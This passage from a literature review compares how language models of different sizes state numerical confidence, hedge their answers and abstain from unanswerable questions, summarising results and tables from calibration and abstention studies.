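However, saturation limits how useful these scores are. Six of the seven models gave scores of 95 or more to over 87% of the questions. Suppose a model gets 35 of 100 questions wrong and scores only five answers below 95. Even if all five are wrong, the other 30 errors get the same near-certain scores as the right answers. The little variation that remained was informative, since questions that more models missed tended to get lower average scores. Cacioli concludes that the models have information about difficulty that this prompt mostly fails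 to bring out.

### An instruction with a strong and harmful effect

In a second condition, Cacioli replaced the percentage with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This did change the models' output. In five of the seven, accuracy on the trivia questions fell to between 0.2% and 4.2%.

The wording probably explains much of the damage. The model had to classify its confidence in "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, but Cacioli put this instruction in the system prompt, before the model had answered anything. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses the same wording, but there each model first answered the question and then saw its answer again in a new prompt. The five models in Cacioli's study still replied in a readable format at least 96% of the time, apparently by writing a confidence class and leaving out the answer.

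The other two models failed in a different way, with mostly unreadable replies. Llama 3.1 8B gave a readable reply only 30.7% of the time, though it kept an accuracy of 65.2% on those replies. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on a larger model's reasoning, gave a readable reply only 13.5% of the time. These failures would count as a large effect if the only measure were whether the instruction changed the output. Cacioli lists the ten-class format, the class names and the ban on reasoning as possible causes, and does not conclude that verbal classes are a bad idea in general.

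Cacioli's study tested one minimal numerical prompt, always took each model's most probable next token, and used only trivia questions. A richer prompt might produce usable scores from the same models, so Cacioli treats saturation as a product of the model, the prompt and the task together. The study included no model above 9 billion parameters, so it does not show whether larger models would have done better on the same prompt.

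### Longer prompts helped large models and hurt small ones

In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested 17 prompts on 11 models and ten sets of questions. They compared three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Gemma 1.1, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5) with a group that included open models of 32 to 110 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Slightly rewording the prompt to ask for "the probability that your answer is correct" instead of a confidence score helped the smaller models most. More elaborate prompts, with worked examples, a request to rank four guesses, or several such additions at once, made their scores significantly less reliable. The larger models benefited most from those additions. When the prompt asked for a probability and included a longer explanation of what the score should reflect and five examples, their stated confidence was on average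 within 7 percentage points of their accuracy.

This resembles the FLAN result from 2021, in which the same technique helped large models and harmed small ones. It is the nearest thing in this literature to a capability threshold for an uncertainty instruction. The experiment doesn't show where the threshold lies, because it included no model of known size between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also judged reliability mainly by calibration and by how varied the scores were, and neither measure shows whether the low scores went to the wrong answers.

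The smallest model in the experiment, Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters, was almost equally accurate whatever confidence it stated. When the prompt contained examples with made-up scores such as 47% or 89%, the model often copied one of them. Copied scores can look like an improvement because they are spread over the scale and many are modest. Yang and colleagues therefore discarded them, and left the 2B model out of their main comparison.

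The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced all of these models. Stated confidence was too high at every size, and most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy. Shen found the same two years later with newer models. But Yang and colleagues also noticed that in some families, stated confidence began to fall beyond a certain size.

### Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters

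The Llama 2 family has the clearest example of such a fall. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, fine-tuned all three sizes on two classification tasks, then asked each model for a prediction and a confidence percentage. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the other was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

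| Llama 2 size | Inference: accuracy | Inference: average stated confidence | Paraphrase: accuracy | Paraphrase: average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 85.5% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| 13B | 88.3% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 98.8% |
| 70B | 91.1% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 93.8% |

The two smaller models put nearly every score in the top tenth of the scale. The 70B model used a wider range, and on the inference task only 53% of its scores were 90 or above. Its stated numbers were lower, so higher accuracy cannot explain this difference. The 7B model's output probabilities did contain graded information, since they gave its chosen label 90% or more on only 53% of the inference questions.

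This is weak evidence for a threshold somewhere between 13 and 70 billion parameters. A wider range of scores is useful only if the model gives the lower scores to its wrong answers. Rai and colleagues calculated their calibration measures from output probabilities rather than stated scores, so those measures do not establish whether the 70B model did this. The extra training on two narrow tasks may also have affected how the models of different sizes use numbers. Llama 2 is from 2023, and the newer families do not show the same break.

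### Larger comparisons find weaker trends

In the broadest comparison of stated confidence, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They asked each model for a short explanation, an answer, and a confidence from 0 to 100. Alibaba's Qwen3 models are the most useful for studying size because they come in six sizes with similar training. Each size can also run in a thinking mode, where the model writes out longer reasoning before it answers.

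| Qwen3 size | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.519 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.499 | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| 4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| 14B | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.704 | 0.750 |
| 32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.689 | 0.733 |

Outside thinking mode, ECE falls with each increase in model size, but Shen's explanation accounts for nearly all of the drop. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is 90 to 93% for all six models, so the 32B model states about the same average confidence as the 0.6B model.

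AUROC, by contrast, starts near chance, rises to about 0.7 by 4 billion parameters and then stops improving. The differences of a few points between scores evidently become informative in this range, even though the average score does not change. In thinking mode, most of the rise comes earlier, between 0.6 and 1.7 billion. Since a model has the same number of parameters in both modes, the relevant limit seems to be what it can work out before it states a number.

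These figures leave out replies that did not follow the format. Tao and colleagues excluded 17% of replies on average, and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 for Qwen3 0.6B. Thinking models sometimes ran out of space before answering, probably more often on hard questions, so the last column may overstate their scores. In other families, scores rise more gradually with size. Gemma 3 scores 0.513 at 1 billion parameters, 0.616 at 4 billion, 0.678 at 12 billion and 0.718 at 27 billion.

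AUROC can vary as much between tests as between model sizes. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.52 on TruthfulQA and 0.54 on ARC in Shen's study, 0.60 on MMLU-Pro in Tao and colleagues' study, and 0.68 on Cacioli's trivia questions. On mathematics problems, AUROC can fall as model size increases. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports 0.691 for Qwen3 at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.641 at 4 billion and 0.640 at 8 billion, before any training in stating confidence.

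The weakest of the three models in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) solved only 27% of the problems, and it may be easier for a model to tell hopeless problems from easy ones than to spot a small mistake in a problem it can almost solve.

Studies that mix several ways of measuring confidence also find only weak trends with model size. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten methods on 11 models, whose known sizes run from 7 to 123 billion parameters. Larger models did slightly better, but often inconsistently across methods and families. Two other 2026 papers look at models that check their own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* finds that self-checking improves from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters within the Qwen family but has no steady relationship with size across families. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their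 Confidence* finds that small models rank their errors about as well as larger ones.

Xia and colleagues also drew several answers to the same question and checked whether a model's confidence changed when the meaning of the answer did. On a set of science questions, stated confidence, measured from 0 to 1 and averaged over all 11 models, differed by only 0.03 more between answers with different meanings than between rewordings of the same answer. For P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its answer being true, the figure was 0.18. Stated confidence thus seems to depend little on which answer the model has just given, even in a group that includes some quite large models.

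### How far the ceiling depends on the task and the scale

Saturation does the most harm on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that five models of 3 to 7 billion parameters stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, where they answered 16 to 29% of the questions correctly. On four easier tasks, the stated scores were often about as well calibrated as the models' token probabilities. A nearly fixed high score would produce this pattern, because it is badly wrong only where accuracy is low. Calibration on MMLU-Pro did not follow model size, since the best and worst calibrated models both had about 4 billion parameters and the two 7B models fell in between.

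Small changes in wording could also nearly eliminate the scores. After one rewording of the task, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence score on only 0.2% of the questions in a sentiment test, though it gave one far more often with most of the other wordings. Karmakar and Chatterjee point out that averaging over the wordings would have hidden this failure, because the overall compliance rate would have looked moderate.

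Small models do not always overstate their confidence. In *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026), models judged which emotions a described scene involves and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which was then converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B had an average confidence of 0.47 and an accuracy of 0.84, and Qwen2.5 7B had 0.43 and 0.76. Both models had failed Cacioli's screen because their percentages were almost all high. Changing the task and the scale turned their overconfidence into underconfidence of more than 30 points, so a model's size alone does not determine how high its confidence scores are.

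Large models also often give high confidence scores. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the leading commercial models of 2026 routinely state 90 to 100% confidence but are right less often than that. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 averaged about 98% stated confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried among other material. Stated confidence near 100% is therefore poor evidence that a model is below a capability threshold.

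### Newer small models

The models that Shen and Cacioli tested all came out in 2024 or early 2025, and there are few comparable tests of their successors. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) tests two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B, and three older ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The format caused little trouble. Only 331 of 19,604 scored replies needed a fallback rule, mostly because Ministral put its probability in bold or Llama 3 8B left out a label.

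OpenAI's cheaper models offer an indirect comparison, although the company does not publish their sizes. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 Nano had an expected calibration error of 0.083 and GPT-5 Mini 0.091, against 0.067 for the standard GPT-5. The gap between Nano and the standard model is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of Nano. However, the scores leave out refusals, and Nano refused 19% of the questions while the standard model refused 4%. If Nano refused mainly the harder questions, the comparison makes it look better calibrated than it is.

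*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the most direct evidence on whether newer training helps. It compares confidence on multiple-choice questions in three Qwen models, two of them the same size. AUROC was 0.681 for Qwen3 1.7B, 0.756 for Qwen3 4B and 0.787 for the newer Qwen3.5 4B. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on each type of task fell from 33 points to 24, and then to 6. The larger drop, from 24 to 6, came without any increase in parameters, but Qwen3.5 differs from Qwen3 in both architecture and training, so the comparison cannot show which caused the drop.

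## Does an instruction to hedge change small models less?

Hedging ought to be easier for a small model than stating a percentage, since it only has to put "possibly" or "I think" in front of its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) measured how often models do this by giving 284 multiple-choice exam questions, with 49 prompts, to nine models then in public use, including LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Without a special instruction, 5% of answers contained any wording about certainty. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 16%, and explicitly asking for such wording raised it to 65%.

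Across the prompts, 20% of answers contained a phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge. The two smaller models that Zhou and colleagues single out, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, hedged more often than they claimed certainty, so small models were no less compliant than large ones. Answers that claimed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. These accuracy figures pool all nine models, so they don't show how selectively the small ones hedged.

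Missing hedges matter because people tend to rely on answers without them. In the same paper's experiment with trivia questions, people relied on answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues attribute how rarely models hedge partly to training on human ratings, because raters tended to mark down texts that expressed uncertainty.

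### How the faithfulness score works

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of hedging across model sizes. They tested 16 models on ten datasets, using the question alone and with each of four one-sentence instructions. The "basic" instruction reused the wording about "precisely hedging this answer" that Yona and colleagues had tried in 2024. The other three were to hedge according to the model's genuine confidence, to express doubt as a human would, and to rely on the model's own perception.

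They scored the replies with the measure that Yona and colleagues devised, which compares how decisive an assertion sounds (dec) with how far the model's repeated answers agree with it (its confidence, conf). The score of a reply with *N* assertions is one minus the average gap:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

GPT-4o-Mini answered "A.R. Rahman" when asked who produced the film *Yuva*. This answer has a decisiveness of 1, but only 40% of the repeated answers agreed with it, so it scores 0.40. The model answered "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar" when asked who wrote the screenplay of *Partner*. That answer has a decisiveness of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.10, so it scores 0.85. Both answers are wrong, but the score doesn't measure correctness.

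It can also penalise a model for consistently admitting ignorance. When GPT-4o-Mini replied that the authorship of *The New Troy* was uncertain, most of its repeated answers did the same. The method counted this agreement as a confidence of 1.0, and the reply scored 0.35.

Liu and colleagues sort replies into ten bins by confidence and take the mean of the bins' average scores, which gives each level of confidence equal weight. An always-decisive model gets 0.5 because each of its replies scores exactly its confidence, so the bins average about 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

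### Gains by model size

The 2024 results suggested a threshold, but Gemini Ultra's gain was fragile. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, Gemini Nano, the smallest model in Google's family, scored 0.52 without the hedging instruction and 0.51 with it. Gemini Pro rose from 0.53 to 0.57 and Ultra from 0.54 to 0.70. When Yona and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, Ultra's score fell back to 0.53.

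*MetaFaith* covers more sizes. In the table, the last column uses whichever prompt scored best on each dataset.

| Model | No instruction | Basic instruction | Best prompt per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
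| OLMo 2 13B | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The last column overstates the effect of an instruction for every model. It uses the best of several noisy scores on each dataset, which favors scores that are high by chance. The choices also include the score with no instruction, so the gain can never be negative. Qwen2.5 1.5B appears to gain 0.05 this way, but its average over the four instructions is 0.54, the same as with no instruction.

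Within the Qwen family, the smallest model (1.5B) does respond less. The basic instruction raised its score by 0.01 and the scores of the 7B and 72B models by 0.08. On PopQA, all four instructions lowered the 1.5B model's score, from 0.55 to between 0.42 and 0.52, but raised the scores of the two larger models. This would fit a threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but the evidence comes from only one small model.

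Other families show no cut-off. The basic instruction raised OLMo 2 7B's score by 0.10, more than it raised Qwen2.5 72B's, and raised Tulu 3 70B's by only 0.02. Llama 3.1 gained about as much at 8 billion parameters as at 70 billion. In Liu and colleagues' regression on all 800 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, model size had only a slight effect.

OLMo 2 7B's rise from 0.36 to 0.60 needs a further correction. About four fifths of it came from five mathematics and multiple-choice datasets on which the model started below 0.30, including one at 0.08. An always-decisive model scores 0.5 only if its replies fill all ten bins, so starting scores this low probably reflect empty bins as much as wording. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same problem with scoring models that reason at length, whose confidence often falls in a narrow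 range, and adapts the bins to each model's range. On the other five datasets, OLMo 2 7B gained an average of 0.10 with the best prompts, the same as the two larger Qwen models gained overall.

Post-training seems to matter more than size. Tulu 3 starts from the same pretrained models as Llama 3.1 but has different post-training, and its 70B version scores 0.39 with the basic instruction, against Llama's 0.56. Instruction tuning also helped: the instruction raised the score of the Llama 3.1 8B base model by 0.02 and that of its instruction-tuned version by 0.05. Liu and colleagues report that, with the best prompt for each, Tulu 3 8B's score rises from 0.52 to 0.53 to 0.55 over three stages of post-training, and they suggest that reinforcement learning, the last stage, may help models follow such instructions. With the basic instruction, however, the score rises from 0.46 to 0.48 and then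 falls to 0.43 after reinforcement learning.

### What indiscriminate hedging would score

A higher faithfulness score does not have to come from selective hedging. Suppose a model words every answer with the same decisiveness *d*, whatever its confidence, and its replies spread evenly over the ten bins. The average gap is then

$$\frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - d(1-d)$$

so the model scores 0.5 + *d*(1 − *d*). At *d* = 1 this is the familiar 0.5. But people read "probably" as a chance of about 70%, and a model that put "probably" in front of every answer would score 0.71. A constant "about even" would score 0.75. Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, but this holds only if the model switches between the two extremes of the scale. If it picked levels evenly from the whole scale, it would score 0.67.

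A model that added "probably" to a random half of its answers would score about 0.61, which is as good as almost any score in the table. The larger Qwen models' gains therefore don't establish that they hedged the right answers. The 1.5B model may have been just as selective, and its score may have stayed flat because it hedged less often or in more extreme terms.

*MetaFaith* also tests whether models hedge more on datasets where they are less confident, by correlating each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across datasets. It found little sign of this at any size. The correlation was 0.13 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.05 for 7B and 0.12 for 72B, and none of these differs reliably from zero. Only two of the 16 models had a clear positive correlation, the Llama 3.1 8B base model (0.65) and Tulu 3 8B after its first stage of post-training (0.40). Neither had yet been trained on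 preferences between answers, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that raters dislike expressed doubt. Because the measure uses averages, it can miss selective hedging within a dataset.

Newer models still score in this range. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues put the scores of current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, and a model could reach any of these scores by hedging without regard to its confidence.

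### Longer prompts about self-awareness

Liu and colleagues then tried metacognitive prompts, which tell a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. They put these in the system prompt and kept the basic instruction in the question. The most successful version also listed 17 hedges with a probability for each, such as 0.71 for "likely" and 0.21 for "unlikely".

With these prompts, the smallest model gained about as much as the largest. Qwen2.5 rose from 0.55 to 0.63 at 1.5 billion parameters, from 0.59 to 0.67 at 7 billion and from 0.60 to 0.69 at 72 billion. All 14 models in this part of the study ended up between 0.63 and 0.69. The 1.5B model responded to a longer instruction after failing to respond to the short one, so a capability threshold based on the short instruction would have applied only to that wording.

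Much of the improvement came from the list of hedges. On PopQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.51 with the basic instruction, 0.60 with the list alone, and 0.63 or 0.64 when the prompt also described the model as self-aware. Such a list offers many moderate phrases, which raise the score even when a model uses them at random. Of the 140 averages for a single model on a single dataset, only two exceed 0.75, the score a model would get by always saying "about even". Both are from Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 0.77 and 0.79 on two sets of exam questions. These two scores are the best evidence of selective hedging in these results, although unevenly filled bins could also have produced them.

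Three graduate students compared 120 pairs of response sets and preferred those from the metacognitive prompt in 83% of cases. The responses came from GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, so this check did not cover the small open models.

Other elaborate prompts had mixed effects. Asking a model to review its answer and rewrite it with suitable hedges raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.64 on three sets of factual questions, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 0.58 to 0.53. Llama 3.1 70B's score did not change.

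### Do different hedges mark different levels of confidence?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, in which case a reader could learn what it means by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including Qwen3 in five sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Every prompt asked for hedged answers. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence, again measured by repeated sampling, across the sentences that contained it.

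The confidence that a hedge signalled depended heavily on the subject. In Qwen3 32B's answers to PopQA, which includes questions about obscure films, "probably" marked an average confidence of 0.66 and "possibly" 0.50. On a set of science questions, the averages were 0.96 for "probably" and 0.86 for "possibly", so "possibly" signalled more confidence there than "probably" did on PopQA.

Larger models were more consistent across datasets. When Liu and Cohan used a hedge's average confidence on one dataset to predict the model's confidence on another, the typical error fell gradually, with no obvious threshold, from 0.26 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.21, 0.20, 0.15 and finally 0.13 at 32 billion. But larger models did not distinguish better between hedges. The spread of the hedges' confidence levels within a dataset, divided by their mean, fell from 0.24 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.17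 in the largest. Part of that fall may only reflect the larger models' higher average confidence, which lowers the ratio.

They also added one sentence telling the model that it had high metacognitive sensitivity and excellent awareness of its own uncertainty. The spread shrank in all four models, from 0.17 to 0.12 in Qwen3 32B and from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B, so different hedges marked more similar levels of confidence than before. This supports the suspicion that such prompts improve the faithfulness score by changing the wording, without tying each phrase more closely to the model's confidence. But the added sentence was much shorter than the prompts in *MetaFaith* and had no list of hedges. All four models also had at least 8 billion parameters, and the 1.5B model's gain, which matters most for a capability threshold, has not been checked this way.

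## Do small models decline the right questions when allowed to?

A model allowed to say "I don't know" might do so because it lacks the answer, such as the birthplace of an obscure footballer, or because nobody could answer the question. For example, "When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?" contains a false premise, and nobody can calculate a dog's dose of a drug at 5 milligrams per kilogram without the dog's weight. A larger model can answer more birthplace questions, so it has fewer questions to decline for the first reason, but it still can't calculate the dose without the weight. Many abstention instructions cover both cases in one sentence, though a model needs different information for each.

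### What confidence in an answer can detect

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured how well a model's confidence in its answer picks out each kind. Confidence means the probabilities of the answer's tokens, not a stated number. Five instruction-tuned models answered up to 300 questions each from SelfAware, the 2023 dataset that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. They also answered 1,000 questions from CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them chosen because they contain a false premise. The table gives AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

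| Model | Right vs wrong answers (SelfAware) | Answerable vs unanswerable (SelfAware) | Sound vs false premise (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The first column shows a useful internal signal even at 2 billion parameters. The other two show no sign that larger models' confidence better reflects whether a question has an answer. The largest model scores lowest on SelfAware and highest on CREPE, and both scores are close to chance.

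The middle column partly reflects these models' limited knowledge. They got only 28 to 42% of the answerable questions right, and their confidence was about as low on wrong answers as on answers to unanswerable questions, so it did not separate most answerable questions from unanswerable ones. This might not matter to a developer who only wants to withhold bad answers, since a minimum confidence level would remove both kinds. CREPE is a harder problem because the models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound questions, so no minimum level would help.

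Invented names are an exception. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about real and nonexistent countries, the model's confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.90, because unfamiliar names lowered its confidence. False premises made of familiar words do not have this effect.

Asking the models directly whether a question rested on a false premise helped a little. When Wagner did this with CREPE questions, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" gave AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67 for four of the five models. Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.43 because it treated nearly every question as sound, but the smaller Gemma 2 2B scored 0.66.

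### An instruction to challenge false premises

Wagner then told two of the models to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering it. Without this instruction, neither model explicitly challenged any of the 120 false premises. With it, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

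These challenges detect false premises with an AUROC of 0.59 for Llama and 0.49 for Qwen. About a quarter of the questions in the full CREPE test set have a false premise, and at that rate roughly 70% of Llama's challenges and 75% of Qwen's would target questions with no false premise. Both models followed the instruction, but Qwen's challenges were no more selective than the random hedges in the earlier example of one hundred questions.

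To make the models selective again, Wagner trained a classifier on each model's activations and gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the classifier rated most doubtful. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, while Qwen challenged 41% and 16%. So the models could follow the instruction, but they did not use the information in their own activations to apply it selectively.

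### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a much larger scale, with 20 models and over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have false premises or missing details, and others ask about matters of opinion, unsolved problems, or events too recent for the model to know about. A reply counts as abstention if it expresses doubt, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

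Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. However, its prompt included the correct label for each question, which could have biased it towards agreement and made the tested models look more selective than they were.

The paper bases its conclusion that scale has almost no effect on abstention mainly on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models. It also includes results for Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 with different post-training.

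| Post-training of Llama 3.1 | Recall at 8B | Recall at 70B | Recall at 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.44 | 0.49 | – |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Tulu 3, after tuning on example answers | 0.43 | 0.57 | – |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 0.53 | 0.67 | – |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.66 | – |

With Meta's post-training recipe, models score about the same from 8 to 405 billion parameters, but with Tulu 3's, the 70B model scores 14 or 15 points higher than the 8B model at every stage. Tulu 3's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which may have raised its scores, but this would apply to both sizes.

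Further training in reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built on, and abstention recall fell by 24 percentage points on average. From Qwen2.5 32B to s1.1 32B, the reasoning model built on it, recall fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 0.75 to 0.80. When the researchers removed the context from a mathematics problem and left only "How many bolts in total does it take?", s1.1 treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000, even though it had written in its reasoning that it needed more context.

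Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a long system prompt that told models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. This raised recall in both standard and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. But they doubt that the prompt fixes the models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

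*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests models that answer questions about their physical surroundings. Prompts to abstain raised recall but lowered precision. Larger models abstained better within the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families, but size did not predict abstention across families.

Model families can differ greatly. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 plausible-sounding things that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Llama 3.1 8B accepted the invention as real in 7.3% of its replies and Qwen2.5 7B in 9.1%, compared with 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for the larger Gemma 3 12B. The models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about real things, so part of Llama's low figure may reflect a general readiness to decline.

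### Do flat scores contradict a threshold?

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the Llama model sizes without their abstention prompt, so the flat scores do not measure the effect of an instruction. Two models that abstain equally often without an instruction may respond quite differently to one.

Meta's 8B model abstained about as often as its 405B model, which is evidence against the idea that a model needs well over 8 billion parameters to recognise unanswerable questions. But AbstentionBench includes no model below 7 billion parameters, so its results would not reveal a threshold at 1 or 3 billion.

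The small Llama 3.1 model did about as well as the two larger ones, but it still did not do well, since all three answered about a third of the questions they should have declined. The 8B model did worst on questions with false premises, with a recall of 0.53, against 0.95 for questions about recent events. A model can recognise many questions about recent events from their wording alone, but it has to know something about Orwell to see what is wrong with the question about *Tom Sawyer*.

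### Permission to leave the answer blank

*Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs* tested nine open models on 247 obscure factual questions that do have answers, based on random Wikipedia pages. The models answered under two system prompts. One specified only the answer format, and the other added "you may leave the answer blank if you don't know". A judge model classified each reply as correct, incorrect or doubt.

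When allowed to leave a blank, the models expressed doubt on 17.4% of the questions they had previously answered wrong (95% confidence interval 15.2 to 19.7%) and 9.5% of those they had answered right (6.4 to 13.1%). They therefore doubted selectively, nearly twice as often on wrong answers, but the benefit is small. If a model had 50 right and 50 wrong answers, these rates would remove about five right and nine wrong ones, and accuracy on the rest would be 52%, up from 50%. As a flag for errors, the new doubts have an AUROC of 0.54.

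Llama 405B and Qwen 72B showed the largest gaps between wrong and right answers, and were also the most accurate models under the first prompt. OpenAI's GPT-oss models showed no clear gap, although even the smaller one has about 20 billion parameters. The DeepSeek reasoning models were closer to GPT-oss than to Llama. Selectivity may therefore grow with ability, but size alone does not guarantee it.

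Very small models do decline questions when allowed to. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which uses medical multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 0.6B abstained on 17 to 37% of questions, depending on the condition. Gemma 3 4B, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B never abstained on more than 9%. The 0.6B model's accuracy was 20 to 27% without the option to abstain and 14 to 20% with it. If those figures count abstentions as misses, the model was right on 21 to 24% of the questions it answered, which is no better than without the option. So the smallest model abstained most but showed no sign of choosing the right questions. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, found that some distilled models chose an abstention option on up to 95% of science questions where it was never correct.

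### Second Guess

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) presents a way to use an "I don't know" option even when a model rarely picks it. The model first answers a multiple-choice question with four options, then answers it again with "I don't know" inserted at a random place among them. If the two answers match, the method keeps that answer. If the model changes to anything else, including another wrong answer, the method records an abstention.

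This works because adding an option slightly changes the probabilities of the others. If a model gives the four original options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, a small change leaves the first one on top. If the probabilities are 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the same change can easily put another option first. A switch in the model's answer therefore shows that it was close to guessing, whether or not it can report this. Like repeated sampling, the method uses inconsistency to detect uncertainty, but it needs only two queries and no access to probabilities.

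Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table adds up their counts for the original version of each model across all 400 questions.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Wrong answers that changed | Right answers that changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy on unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | 15 | 54% | 21% | 57% | 69% |
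| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 49% | 12% | 65% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 12 | 52% | 19% | 56% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 44% | 12% | 61% | 71% |

Across all four, the models chose "I don't know" only 32 times in 1,600 questions, 21 of them on questions they had first got wrong. That choice detects errors with an AUROC of only 0.51. Treating every changed answer as a sign of doubt flags 322 of the 644 wrong answers and only 149 of the 956 right ones, which raises the AUROC to 0.67. A developer who looked only at how often the models declined would conclude that the option had no effect. The 2B model gained about as much from the method as the 8B model, so there is no sign of a threshold in this range.

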